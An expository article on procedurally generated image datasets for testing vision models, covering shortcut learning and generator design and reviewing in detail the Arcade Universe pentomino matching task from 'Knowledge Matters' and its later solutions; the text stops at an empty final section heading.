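# Procedurally generated image datasets for testing vision models, from Arcade Universe to vision-language models

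## Generated image sets and why researchers build them

A procedurally generated image dataset is a set of pictures that a computer program, called a generator, draws using stated rules and random numbers. The generator also records the correct answer for each picture. The pictures may be as plain as white shapes on a black background or as elaborate as a frame from a video game. Some researchers train models on them, but many build them for testing, because writing the rules lets them control what changes from one picture to the next. Lacoste, Rodríguez and colleagues gave the usual motive in *Synbols* (2020). They argued that because benchmarks drive progress in machine learning, the field needs datasets that test specific properties and failure modes of its algorithms.

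Photographs seldom give that control. Suppose a classifier, a model that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of categories, labels cow photographs correctly almost every time. Most photographed cows stand on grass, so a model that had only learned to detect grass would score nearly as well as one that had learned to detect cows, and testers could not tell the two apart from the score. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls a rule like "grass means cow" a shortcut. Grass predicts the label in the data at hand, but it is not the property the tester wants to measure, and the rule fails when the cow is on a beach.

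Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave a commercial labelling service three photographs of cows, on pasture and on beaches. For pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For beaches, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow". The paper's main experiment provides stronger evidence, using pictures from automatic wildlife cameras at 20 places in the American Southwest. A classifier trained on pictures from ten of these places mislabelled 19.06% of new animal pictures from the same places and 41.04% of pictures from places absent from its training data. A new place can change the camera and the light as well as the background. When the researchers cropped the pictures to the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the second was still more than double the first. Cropping removes most of the scenery,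 so scenery is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the gap, and the rest cannot be identified from the photographs.

Researchers can learn more by cutting photographs up. *Noise or Signal* (2020) sorted part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into nine broad classes and separated the objects from their backgrounds. A model trained only on the backgrounds did much better than chance, even on the uncut photographs, so backgrounds carry useful information about the class. To test whether a model trained on whole photographs uses that information, the protocol in *Inference Dynamics* (2026) compares pairs of images. Each pair shows the same cut-out object, with the same pixels, position and scale, once on a background from its own class and once on a random background. Two images that differ in only one factor are called a counterfactual pair. The protocol also tests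 the object on a blanked-out background to check whether the result depends on which random background was used.

This works well for backgrounds, but researchers can't turn a cow around in a photograph or move the sun behind it. Reliance on backgrounds also remains a concern with newer models. According to *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), models of the CLIP family, which score how well a caption fits an image, may recognise a water ouzel by the water around it. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in larger models that answer in text.

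### How a generator works

A generator can choose the animal and the background separately. *PUG* (2023) presents several image sets that researchers at Meta and in Montreal rendered with the Unreal game engine. One of them, PUG: Animals, shows 70 animals on 64 backgrounds, in 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera orientations. It includes every combination, for a total of 215,040 images (70 × 64 × 3 × 4 × 4). If a model recognises an elephant on a road but not the same elephant, at the same size and angle, in a museum, the change of background caused the failure. Every animal appears equally often on every background, so a model cannot identify the animal from the background alone.

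Every generated image set has five parts. The factors of variation are the properties that the program sets separately, here animal, background, size, texture and camera. A sampling rule decides which values occur together and how often. A drawing routine turns the chosen values into pixels, and a label rule turns them into the correct answer. The random seed is a number that starts the program's sequence of pseudo-random choices, so running the program again with the same seed produces the same picture. If z stands for the factor values and s for the seed, the image is x = G(z, s) and the label is y = L(z), so no one labels the image by eye. The cow problem concerns the sampling rule. In photographs, grass is far more likely when a cow is present than it is in general. A generator can make P(animal, background) equal to P(animal) × P(background), so that neither gives any information about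 the other.

*Chronological Blindness* (2026), for example, tests whether a model can place a picture in the course of some process, and it draws all its images with a single function. The function takes the kind of process, the stage number and a seed, and returns a 256 by 256 pixel picture made of colour gradients, rectangles, ellipses, lines, blur and noise. Because the stage number is an input, the label is exact and annotators have nothing to dispute.

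Exact labels matter most for properties that people would label badly or not at all. Martin and Wallis (2025), in *Controlled Synthetic Environments for Studying Mid-Level Vision*, used Blender, a free 3D rendering program, to build a pipeline that outputs each image with the outline of every object, the depth of the scene and the direction each surface faces. They can also vary the objects' colour while holding size and shape constant, to see how much colour alone contributes to a model's ability to tell objects from the background.

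New images are also quick to generate. The PUG team rendered one image in about a second and, with 64 graphics processors, the whole animal set in about an hour. Larger test sets give more precise estimates of a model's error rate. If a model errs on a share p of n independent test images, the 95% margin around that share is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At an error rate of 20%, the margin is 3.5 percentage points either way with 500 images and 0.35 with 50,000. A tester can also generate the images after the model has finished training, so they cannot have been in any web crawl it learned from.

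A generator's rules can still be flawed. Geirhos and colleagues use a toy set of drawn stars and moons in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The stars were also larger. Every label was correct, yet a model could classify every image correctly by position, or by counting white pixels, without using shape. The drawing code can also make one factor change another. In *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, Sarkar (2026) deliberately built a faulty generator in which the "rough" drawing style enlarged the object by 30% and the "sketchy" style shrank it by 21%. For each factor, Sarkar grouped the test images by its value and computed F, the variance of the model's loss (a measure of how wrong its answers are) between the groups divided by the variance within them. A large F means that the factor matters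 to the model's errors. Compared with a clean generator, the faulty one raised F for style from 2.4 to 7.1 and lowered F for size from 11.4 to 3.6. Anyone relying on the factor names would have attributed to style an effect that was partly due to size. The audit revealed the fault only because Sarkar had the clean generator for comparison, and it covers only the factors that the program lists.

Results on generated images may not apply to real ones. *Chronological Blindness* warns that its results concern regular visual features that correspond to a stage by construction, not reasoning about time in photographs. *LychSim* (2026), which describes a recent simulator, notes that researchers have widely adopted synthetic benchmarks despite the gap between synthetic and real images. Measuring this gap requires experiments on both kinds of image.

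The word "synthetic" covers both procedurally generated images, which follow explicit rules, and model-generated images, which come from a neural network such as a diffusion model. The network may not produce the content requested, so the labels of model-generated images are not correct by construction. Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026), in *What Makes a Gavagai?*, used reference pictures to guide an image model in generating animals with a specified shape, texture and pattern. They checked all 1,600 results by eye and kept 1,103, as nearly a third had at least one property wrong. The pipeline in *VisionFoundry* (2026) uses another AI model for this checking, which is quicker but makes the labels only as reliable as that model. Model-generated images can look far more natural than drawn ones, which justifies the extra work for many purposes.

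### Models and scores

Experiments on these images use four main types of model. In a fully connected network, every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the previous layer, and the design includes no information about which pixels are neighbours. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so it processes a pattern the same way wherever it appears. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and updates each patch with information from all the others, using weights that depend on their content. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and outputs text, usually by passing the output of an image network to a language model.

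A model's architecture can determine which shortcuts are available to it. In the stars and moons example, a fully connected network learned the positions of the shapes. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network could not have taken that shortcut because of its design.

Training error is the share of wrong answers on the images a model learned from, and test error is the share on new images. Both need to be compared with the chance level, the score expected from guessing. This is 50% on a yes-or-no task with equal numbers of each answer, but some tasks are unbalanced. In the test by Ogata and colleagues, the model gets one example of an invented category and several counterexamples, and must then classify eight more images as belonging to the category or not. Only two belong, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 75% of the time. Ogata and colleagues therefore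 report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on images that belong and the accuracy on images that don't, which gives such a model 50%.

The meaning of a low test error depends on where the test images came from. Researchers usually shuffle one pool of images and split it, so the training and test sets follow the same distribution and contain the same shortcuts. The fully connected network did very well on new stars and moons in the corners where they had appeared during training, but did no better than chance when the objects moved. A generator lets researchers plan such changes. They can test a model on factor values that never occurred in training, such as new backgrounds, or on held-out combinations, such as a cow on a beach when the training images showed cows and beaches only separately.

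*PUG* reports both sorts of test. A standard convolutional network trained on the animals against 50 backgrounds, with over 99% training accuracy, reached 80% on the 14 unseen backgrounds, and markedly less when trained on only 30. Showing some of the animals on every background during training lowered accuracy, even though the test then contained unfamiliar pairings but no unfamiliar backgrounds. In the equivalent test for textures, showing at least ten animals with every texture during training raised accuracy.

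### Three kinds of claim

Researchers use generated images to draw three kinds of conclusions: that a model can do X, that it cannot do X, and that it does X using Y. The same score may support one of these conclusions but provide almost no evidence for another.

A single success is enough to show that a model has an ability, provided that nothing except that ability could have produced it. The image set must therefore rule out other explanations. In a test of shape recognition, position and size must carry no information about the label, and the test images must be new, preferably with combinations of features that were left out of training. The conclusion then holds for the range of images that the generator covers. If a model can tell stars from moons at any position and size on a black background, that does not show that it can do so against a photograph of the sky.

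Showing that a model cannot do something is harder than showing that it can, because a failure has many possible causes. Sarkar trained a network to name three shapes in dSprites, a standard set of small drawn figures, after arranging the training images so that horizontal position predicted the shape and only a few orientations occurred. The network reached 49.9% on balanced test images, where guessing gives about 33%. After further training with 3,000 images chosen to repair the two defects, it reached 79.0%. The low score had come largely from the training data and was a poor measure of what the network could learn. The choice of model matters as much as the training data. In the test by Ogata and colleagues, Qwen3-VL, an open-weight VLM with 8 billion parameters, had a balanced accuracy of 0.563, and several other small models were even closer to 0.5, while Gemini 4 Argon reached 0.904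 and GPT-6.1 Terra 0.886. Someone with access only to the small models might have concluded that VLMs cannot learn a category in this way. Even the two large models did substantially better when the instructions specified which kinds of attribute to consider. A failure supports the claim that these models did not do a task with this training and these instructions. Concluding that models cannot do it takes either a proof or a long and varied series of failures, and after any such series the next attempt could still succeed.

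Accuracy on ordinary test images, however high, cannot show that a model answers by means of Y, since shape, position and pixel count all fit the stars and moons equally well. To test that, one has to change Y, keep the rest fixed and see whether the answer changes, which is the purpose of counterfactual pairs. A model that avoids one shortcut may still not be using the intended property. In a second experiment, Sarkar added a penalty to training to stop a network from relying on, among other things, how busy the background was. F for the background fell from 89.8 to 9.8, but F for the camera angle, which had not mattered before, rose from 2.2 to 134.5. Even a clean result of this kind only identifies the information on which the answer depends. Finding out how the network computes the answer from that information requires looking inside the network.

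### Image sets before 2013

Researchers wanted to control what varies in image sets before they had generators. NORB, a New York University set that LeCun and colleagues introduced in 2004, consists of photographs taken under tightly controlled conditions. According to NYU's *Datasets* page, two cameras recorded 50 toys in five categories under 6 lighting conditions, from 9 elevations and 18 directions. That makes 97,200 images, and every additional factor would have multiplied the work in the studio.

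A program can generate many images with little work. Among the early sets are the BabyAI School images, some of which ask a learner to tell three simple shapes apart, while others pair an image with a question and an answer. Larochelle, Erhan and colleagues (2007) took a more systematic approach in *An Empirical Evaluation of Deep Architectures on Problems with Many Factors of Variation*. Deep networks had so far shown good results mainly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that many methods already handled well, and the Montreal group wanted something between MNIST and NORB. They rotated the digits by random angles and added backgrounds of random noise or patches of downloaded pictures. They also drew rectangles, which the learner had to classify as taller or wider, and white regions, which it had to classify as convex (without dents or holes) or not.

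The convex regions show how much thought a label rule can need. The program made a convex region by intersecting half-planes at random. For the other class it joined several convex regions together, but such a union may happen to be convex itself, so the program checked every pair of pixels and kept only the regions that failed the test for convexity. The researchers also adjusted the settings until both classes had the same average number of white pixels, which stops a learner from simply counting them. (Equal averages do not guarantee equal spreads, so some trace of the cue may have survived.)

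The error rates, given as percentages on 50,000 test images, are for a support vector machine and two neural networks. The support vector machine was a leading classical method at the time. One network has a single hidden layer, and the other is a deep belief network, an early deep model that learned one layer at a time before its final training.

| Task | Guessing | Support vector machine (Gaussian kernel) | One hidden layer | Deep belief network |
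|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain digits | 90 | 3.03 | 4.69 | 3.11 |
| Rotated digits | 90 | 10.38 | 17.62 | 12.30 |
| Digits on random noise | 90 | 14.58 | 20.04 | 6.73 |
| Digits on picture patches | 90 | 22.61 | 27.41 | 16.31 |
| Rotated digits on picture patches | 90 | 32.62 | 42.17 | 28.51 |
| Rectangle outlines | 50 | 2.15 | 7.16 | 2.60 |
| Rectangles made of picture patches | 50 | 24.04 | 33.20 | 22.50 |
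| Convex regions | 50 | 19.13 | 32.25 | 18.63 |

The support vector machine and the deep network do equally well on plain digits. The deep network does much better on digits with backgrounds and slightly worse on rotated digits, differences that one overall score would have hidden. The group then asked why backgrounds made of picture patches hurt performance so much more than noise did, and suspected the resemblance between neighbouring pixels. To test this, they generated six more sets in which only the correlation between nearby background pixels changed, while the brightness of each single pixel kept the same distribution. Photographs could not have supplied these images. The errors of all three methods they tried (the two above and another deep network) rose with the correlation.

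In all these tasks the answer is a property of one object, but in *bugland*, a small library that Olivier Breuleux put online in May 2011, it depends on a relation between objects. The library scatters white pixel patterns, or "bugs", over a black background. Its ready-made sets place three tetrominoes (figures of four joined squares, as in Tetris) or three pentominoes (figures of five) in each image. Two are alike and one is different, and the task is to find the odd one out. Recognising a single figure does not help, because the same figure may be the odd one in one image and half of the matching pair in the next, so the learner has to compare figures. Arcade Universe, which builds on bugland's code, turned that comparison into a yes-or-no question.

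## Arcade Universe and the three-shape matching task

An Arcade Universe image contains three small white shapes, and the learner has to decide whether all three are the same. In *Knowledge Matters*, Gülçehre and Bengio (2016) used this task to test the general claim that a learner working alone tends to get stuck on concepts built from other concepts, and that guidance on the intermediate steps solves the problem. They put a first version of the paper online in January 2013 and published the final version in a journal in 2016, with the same task but a different interpretation of the results.

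### How the program draws an image

Every image is 64 by 64 pixels, and every pixel is black or white. The program first draws a label at random, 1 for "all the same" or 0 for "not all the same", and then chooses three pentominoes to fit it. It rotates each pentomino by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and draws it at single or double size. It then divides the image into an 8-by-8 grid of blocks, each 8 by 8 pixels, picks three different blocks at random and centres one shape in each. Every shape fits inside its block, so no two shapes overlap.

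Centring each shape in its block simplifies the task, because a block can then look only 81 different ways. It is either empty or contains one of ten shapes in one of four rotations and one of two sizes. Every pentomino has five squares, so all shapes of a given size cover the same number of pixels, and counting white pixels doesn't help a learner identify the shape.

The count of ten shapes is slightly uncertain. The paper lists nine (N, P, F, Y, J and Q, and the mirror images of N, F and Y), but its networks have outputs for ten, and the count in its control experiments is also ten. The missing shape is probably another mirror image, perhaps L, which mirrors J.

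With ten shapes, there are about 213 million possible "same" images (41,664 × 512 × 10). There are 64 × 63 × 62 / 6 = 41,664 ways to choose three blocks out of 64. Each of the three shapes has 8 appearances, which gives 8³ = 512 combinations, and all three share one of 10 shapes. With nine shapes, the total is about 192 million.

The count assumes that the eight appearances of a shape all differ, which is safe because none of the listed pentominoes looks the same after a quarter or half turn. In *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, Ramapuram and Webb (2018), who solved the task from the yes-or-no labels alone, also give eight variations per shape. It is less certain that the program picks each shape's size separately, as the count also assumes. One sentence in the paper could mean that all three shapes share a size, which would cut the total to 53 million,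 though the caption of a sample image mentions different scales. On any of these counts, a training set of 80,000 images, about half of them "same", contains a tiny fraction of the possibilities, so memorising it barely helps with new images.

The descriptions of the "different" images are not quite consistent. In the January 2013 abstract of *Knowledge Matters* (2013), one of the three shapes is different, as in bugland. In the journal version, the program selects the three shapes "without replacement", which taken literally would make all of them different. The task would then be easier, because comparing any two shapes would be enough to answer. If two of the three match, a learner that compared only one random pair would wrongly answer "same" for a third of the "different" images, which is a sixth of all images.

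### Why the task is hard

A learner that starts from 4,096 pixel values has to recognise each shape in any rotation and at either size, and pixel overlap is a poor guide to whether two shapes are the same. Y and J are different shapes, but both are a row of four squares with a fifth attached to the side, and at the same size they can share four of their five squares. When a Y is rotated by a quarter turn, it remains the same shape, but only two of its five squares overlap with its original position.

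The learner must then compare the three shapes. Gülçehre and Bengio liken this step to XOR ("exclusive or"), the logical operation that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Neither input alone gives any information about the result. In the matching task, every shape should turn up equally often in "same" and "different" images, so finding an N somewhere leaves both answers equally likely, as does the value of any single pixel. A method that adds up evidence pixel by pixel therefore has no evidence to use, because all the useful information lies in combinations of pixels from different blocks.

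Training also provides little feedback. Each image has a single yes-or-no label, which doesn't show whether a wrong answer came from misjudging a shape or from comparing the shapes incorrectly.

### The guided-learning hypothesis

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent. After each batch of examples, the training program changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Bengio had argued earlier that this process can stall at what he called an effective local minimum. The term covers both a true local minimum, where every small change to the weights increases the error, and a point where the algorithm fails to reduce the error further in reasonable time, since the two are difficult to tell apart in a large network.

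Bengio drew a series of hypotheses about people from this. Stalling becomes more likely as a problem requires more layers of processing, and abstract concepts require many. If the brain also learns by small local changes, a person alone will rarely discover such concepts by chance. The guided-learning hypothesis adds that a person can learn them when others supply hints about the intermediate ideas, so human culture is partly a way to get around an optimization problem. Gülçehre and Bengio relate this to the shaping of animal behaviour, in which a trainer rewards successive steps towards the final act, and to curriculum learning, in which a network gets easier examples first.

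The matching task stands in for an abstract concept because it composes two simpler operations, recognition and comparison. If the hypothesis is right, a learner that gets only the final answers should fail, and one that also gets the identity of each shape should succeed. As a model of human learning the task has an obvious weakness, which Gülçehre and Bengio admit in a footnote: people don't seem to need lessons in the categories of pentomino to solve it. People do, of course, bring long experience of shapes with them, and the networks start with none. (A visual reasoning test by Fleuret and colleagues, which compared people with computers, contains a similar problem.)

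### The structured network and its hints

To supply hints, Gülçehre and Bengio needed a network with a place to put them. They built one in two parts and called it a structured multi-layer perceptron ("multi-layer perceptron" is another name for a fully connected network). The lower part is a small network that processes each of the 64 blocks separately, using the same weights every time. For a block with pixel values p, it computes

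f(p) = g₂(V g₁(Up + b) + c)

Here U and V are tables of learned weights, b and c are learned constants, and g₁ and g₂ are simple nonlinear functions. In the best runs, g₁ replaced negative numbers with zero. The output is typically 11 numbers per block, enough to represent ten shapes and "empty". The upper part is an ordinary fully connected network that takes all 64 × 11 = 704 numbers and produces the final answer.

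A step called standardization comes between the two parts. It subtracts from each number its average over a batch of images and divides the result by its standard deviation. In the journal version, Gülçehre and Bengio report that without this step the structured network did no better than chance, even with hints. In the July 2013 version of the paper, *Knowledge Matters* (Gülçehre and Bengio, 2013), they also describe an exception, a network with no nonlinear function at the output of its lower part, which reached a test error of 25% without standardization or hints. They left that run out of the journal version.

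A hint is an extra training label that gives the shape in a block or marks the block as empty. With hints, the lower part learns from these labels alone, and the upper part then learns the final answer from the lower part's output. Without hints, both parts learn together from the final answer.

The hints help a great deal because they provide 64 labels per image instead of the plain task's one, so 40,000 images come with 2.56 million labels. Among the blocks that contain a shape, each of the 80 possible patterns occurs about 1,500 times. Naming the shapes becomes little more than learning a list of 81 items, the 80 patterns and the empty block, and the lower part learned it perfectly in a single pass through the training images.

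The network's structure also helps. It divides the image into the same blocks that the generator used, so the lower part never receives only part of a shape, and whatever it learns in one block applies in all the others. A plain network has to learn all this from the pixels. Isolating the effect of the hints therefore requires comparing the structured network with and without them, rather than comparing it with a plain network.

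### The main results

Gülçehre and Bengio compared these networks with several standard methods. Nearest neighbours gives a new image the label of the training images most similar to it. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the pixels, and randomized trees combine many such trees. LeNet-5 is a small, classic convolutional network. Maxout and Lp networks use units that combine several weighted sums. Maxout takes the largest sum, and Lp uses a formula that is adjusted during training. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, and in these experiments it provided the structured network's starting weights.

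The table gives the percentage of wrong answers for training sets of three sizes, first on new test images and then on the training images. Random guessing would get 50% wrong.

| Method | Test error, 20,000 images | Test error, 40,000 | Test error, 80,000 | Training error, 20,000 images | Training error, 40,000 | Training error, 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 50.2 | 50.2 | 49.6 | 26.2 | 28.2 | 30.2 |
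| Nearest neighbours | 50.0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 24.7 | 25.3 | 25.6 |
| Decision tree | 48.6 | 49.4 | 49.9 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| Randomized trees | 49.8 | 50.5 | 49.1 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Plain fully connected network | 49.3 | 49.9 | 50.1 | 26.5 | 33.2 | 27.2 |
| LeNet-5 | 49.8 | 49.8 | 49.8 | 50.6 | 49.4 | 50.2 |
| Maxout convolutional network | 49.5 | 50.1 | 44.6 | 14.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected network with Lp units | 50.5 | 45.0 | 31.85 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
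| Structured network started from an autoencoder | 49.7 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 50.5 | 49.8 | 50.3 |
| Structured network, no hints | 48.6 | 36.0 | 12.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Larger, tuned structured network, no hints | – | – | 6.7 | – | – | 5.3 |
| Structured network with hints | 30.7 | 3.1 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |

Hints cut the structured network's test error from 12.4% to 0.01% with 80,000 training images, and from 36.0% to 3.1% with 40,000. With 20,000, the network with hints still got 30.7% of test images wrong. Those errors probably arise in the network's upper part, which is fully connected. An N in the top left block and an N in the bottom right block reach it through different inputs, so it has to learn each shape separately in each block. With 20,000 images, each shape appears in each block only about 94 times.

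The abstract of the journal version still states that black-box methods, meaning here those with no built-in knowledge of the task, could do no better than chance, but the table contradicts this. The network with Lp units had neither the grid nor hints, and its test error fell to 45.0% with 40,000 images and 31.85% with 80,000. The maxout network reached 44.6%. These error rates are high, but too far from 50% to be luck. On 8,000 test images, the number Gülçehre and Bengio mention for their first round of tests, guessing would nearly always give an error rate within about 1.1 points of 50%.

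Gülçehre and Bengio also hadn't exhausted the standard methods. They tried 42 settings for the support vector machine, 64 for the plain network and 36 learning rates for LeNet-5, which they then trained for only eight passes through the images. That was a reasonable effort for 2013. But when they searched further with the structured network, mainly by enlarging its hidden layer, its test error without hints dropped to 6.7%. The lower part of this larger network ended in a softmax, a function that turns its 11 outputs into probabilities adding up to one. In the July 2013 version of their paper, they thought it very likely that the lower part was learning without hints to identify the shape in each block.

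Pretraining the structured network on unlabelled images did not help. Gülçehre and Bengio tried three combinations of autoencoders, and all of them left the network at chance on both training and test images. They also trained a restricted Boltzmann machine, a model that learns which patterns are likely and can generate new ones. Every sample they drew from it was a valid pentomino, so it had evidently learned what the shapes look like. When they used it to initialize a structured network, training error fell to 0% by the 42nd pass, but test error stayed at chance. A good model of how pentominoes look does not by itself group the eight appearances of an N together or separate them from those of its mirror image.

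### Unlimited images, and a brief period of hints

Since a generator can produce new images indefinitely, Gülçehre and Bengio could also train a network without showing it the same image twice. In this online setting, the network can't succeed by memorising, and its error on the incoming images is an estimate of its error on new ones. If the only problem were too few images, online training should solve it.

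A structured network with standardization but no hints partly solved the task, reaching a test error of 27.5% after 1,046,000 images. A similar network without standardization was still at 50.1% after 1,580,000. These two networks differed slightly in size, but in a matched pair trained on 545,400 images, again only the standardized network learned to generalize. Gülçehre and Bengio also trained an ordinary fully connected network with three hidden layers on sets of 40,000 to 320,000 images, and its error stayed near 50% on both training and test images.

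It is unclear whether the run that ended at 27.5% had stalled or had stopped too early. The structured network that reached 12.4% made twenty passes through its 80,000 images, according to the paper, for a total of 1.6 million presentations. The online network received about a million. The settings differed in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence, but the online network may have needed more training.

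In another experiment, Gülçehre and Bengio gave the structured network hints only during its first pass through 40,000 images. Its training error was then 9% and its test error 39%. They went on to train it on the final answers alone, and by the 18th pass both errors were 0%. The same network trained from a random start for the same total number of passes did much worse on the test images.

This result shows that the network can represent a perfect solution, and that ordinary training on 40,000 images with yes-or-no labels can find it from a suitable starting point. The earlier failures must therefore have come from where training leads from a random start. But one pass with hints is a substantial intervention, because the lower part needed only a single pass to learn every shape. That left mostly the comparison for the later training.

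### Replacing the pixels with symbols

Gülçehre and Bengio ran four control experiments to separate the sources of difficulty. They replaced the pixels with a row of zeros and ones describing each block, with all zeros for an empty block. Some descriptions left more of the task to the learner than others.

The simplest description has ten digits, one for each shape, and leaves out rotation and size. A perfect lower part would output this description, so using it as input tests only the comparison. A network with one hidden layer learned the task without error after very few passes, so the XOR-like rule is easy for a neural network once the shapes are known.

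A 16-digit description adds four digits for the rotation and two for the size. It describes the block completely and keeps each property in separate digits, but the learner must learn to ignore the six added digits. Another version uses 80 digits, one for each combination of shape, rotation and size. The codes for an upright N and an N on its side then have nothing in common, so the learner must learn which eight digits belong to the same shape.

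The remaining experiment uses the same 80 digits but counts two blocks as the same only if their shape, rotation and size all match. The learner therefore has 80 kinds of object to compare and doesn't need to group them.

Each pair of percentages below gives the training error and then the test error (or, for the 80-digit descriptions, the error on a separate validation set). Tanh is a smooth S-shaped function that some networks' units apply to their input.

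| Description of each block | What counts as "same" | Support vector machine | Random forest | Tanh network | Maxout network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 digits: shape | Shape | – | – | 0 / 0 | – |
| 16 digits: shape, rotation, size | Shape | 0.0 / 35.6 | 1.3 / 40.5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 80 digits: one per combination | Shape | 11.2 / 32.4 | 24.8 / 48.9 | 0 / 22.5 | 0 / 0 |
| 80 digits: one per combination | Shape, rotation and size | 4.3 / 40.5 | 23.5 / 47.3 | 0 / 25.8 | – |

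For the tanh network, the 80-digit task was about as hard without the grouping (25.8%) as with it (22.5%). Gülçehre and Bengio conclude that the number of possible configurations determines the difficulty, whether they come from many shapes or from many appearances of a few shapes. A likely reason is again that these networks treat every block separately. With 80 digits for each of the 64 blocks, the network has 5,120 inputs, each active only about 59 times in 100,000 training images.

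The maxout network's perfect score on the 80-digit task is some evidence against the guided-learning hypothesis, because it shows that a network can learn a composed task without guidance. The task has two steps, grouping the digits by shape and then comparing the groups, and the network learned both from the final answers alone. Both of its errors stayed at chance for about 120 iterations, then began to fall until the network had solved the task. Anyone who had stopped the run at iteration 100 would have recorded another failure, so a network that appears stuck may still be able to learn.

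The controls also narrow down what makes the images hard. Comparing shapes is easy on its own, and at least one kind of network can group the appearances. When the input is pixels instead of symbols, the network must also tell apart 81 small patterns that overlap heavily, without a label for any of them.

### Failure to train or failure to generalize

Gülçehre and Bengio put most of the blame on optimization. In the strict sense, an optimization failure means that training does not find weights that give a low error on the training images. If training finds such weights and the network still fails on new images, it has failed to generalize, and the usual remedies are more data or regularization, which means constraints that discourage a network from memorising. One can split any test error accordingly:

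test error = training error + (test error − training error)

LeNet-5 had a training error of 50.2% with 80,000 images. It failed to learn even its training images, so an optimization failure explains its poor performance. The large plain network with three hidden layers and the online network without standardization failed in the same way.

In other rows of the main table, networks fit the training images perfectly but did poorly on the test images. The maxout convolutional network classified all 40,000 training images correctly but got 50.1% of the test images wrong. The structured network without hints, trained on 20,000 images, had a training error of zero and a test error of 48.6%. In both cases, optimization in the strict sense had succeeded. As the training set grew to 80,000 images, the structured network's training error stayed at zero and its test error fell to 12.4%, which is the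 usual pattern when a model has too little data. Gülçehre and Bengio had argued in July 2013 that test error should fall with more training images if optimization were not the main problem, and the test error of their own structured network did fall.

*Knowledge Matters* argues that many different settings of the weights fit the training images perfectly, but most of them are useless on new images. Training from a random start tends to end at one of the useless settings, while training from a start with hints ends at a good one. The paper describes this as the difficulty of finding a good local minimum "of generalization error". This is a fair description of the results, and the experiment with one pass of hints supports it, but it stretches the word "optimization" a long way. The training procedure doesn't see the test images, and its objective doesn't distinguish between two settings that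 both give zero training error. If ending at the wrong one counts as an optimization failure, then so does nearly every failure to generalize, and the hypothesis becomes very hard to refute.

One more experiment in the journal version bears on both readings. Gülçehre and Bengio trained the structured network on the hints and the final answers together, using the combined loss

L = λ × L(hints) + (1 − λ) × L(task)

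Gülçehre and Bengio started with λ = 1, so that only the hints counted, and gradually lowered it to 0.1 over 10,000 updates. The training loss fell faster with hints than without, which suggests that hints make optimization easier. The network without hints overfitted the training images and did badly on the validation images. The way they chose settings may have contributed to this. For each condition, they tried many settings (64 with hints, 150 without) and kept the one with the lowest training loss after 20,000 updates, regardless of how it performed on new images.

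With the same network and images, hints about the intermediate step help greatly, which supports a modest form of the guided-learning hypothesis. But the structured network reached 6.7% error without hints, which counts against the stronger claim that a learner needs them.

### How the claims changed

In its January 2013 abstract, *Knowledge Matters* reports that the two-part network learned the task "perfectly" with hints, while all other algorithms did "no better than chance". It attributes the gap to an optimization difficulty caused by composing two highly nonlinear tasks.

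Five revisions followed within six months. By July, Gülçehre and Bengio had found variants that did much better than chance without hints, and they reported this in the abstract. They still called the task "almost impossible" for standard black-box methods and wrote that the problem "basically hinges on" optimization. They also kept eight hypotheses about brains and culture and a passage on the shrinking of the human skull over the last 30,000 years, which some researchers connect with the rise of societies.

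Gülçehre and Bengio revised the journal version in 2014 and published it in 2016. It omits the skull and lists only four hypotheses. The conclusion now calls the task a "toy task" that seems difficult for standard methods, though an earlier section keeps the phrase "almost impossible". The sentence about what the problem hinges on now says that the problem is not only one of regularization but "also involves an optimization difficulty". The interpretation of the online run changed most. In July 2013, Gülçehre and Bengio took the 27.5% error after a million images as a sign that regularization was not the problem. In 2016, they took the same result as evidence that hints help with regularization as well as optimization, because a much larger training set had also reduced the error.

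Both versions end with a list of open questions, including whether a network without hints would eventually solve the task, given enough training time or a different design.

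## How the matching task was later solved

For some time, the best error rate for a plain fully connected network on the matching task was 31.85%, achieved with Lp units. *Mollifying Networks* (Gulcehre, Moczulski and colleagues, 2016) lowered it to 24.85% with a training method that starts from a very simple network and gradually makes it more complex. At first, almost every unit copies the layer below, and added noise keeps the others nearly linear, so training begins on a problem without bad local minima. The method then reduces the copying and the noise until the full six-layer network remains. The same network had an error rate of 30.5% when trained on the same 80,000 images without this method. Making training easier therefore helped, as the optimization account predicts, but the network still got about a quarter of the answers wrong.

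Two years later, Ramapuram and Webb solved the task with ordinary methods. Their fully connected network has five layers of 32, 64, 12, 32 and 8 units and learned from the yes-or-no labels alone. It has only about 135,000 weights, nearly all between the pixels and the first layer. Nothing in its design reflects the 8-by-8 grid, and it would learn just as well if someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way.

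Ramapuram and Webb report that the network reached 100% accuracy on 54,000 held-out images after training on 486,000. When trained on 80,000 images, as in the earlier experiments, it had an error of 1%. Only this 1% is directly comparable with the structured network's error of 6.7% without hints and 0.01% with them. The extra images alone can't explain the 100% accuracy, since the large plain network of the 2016 paper stayed at chance with 320,000 training images.

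### Which change made the difference

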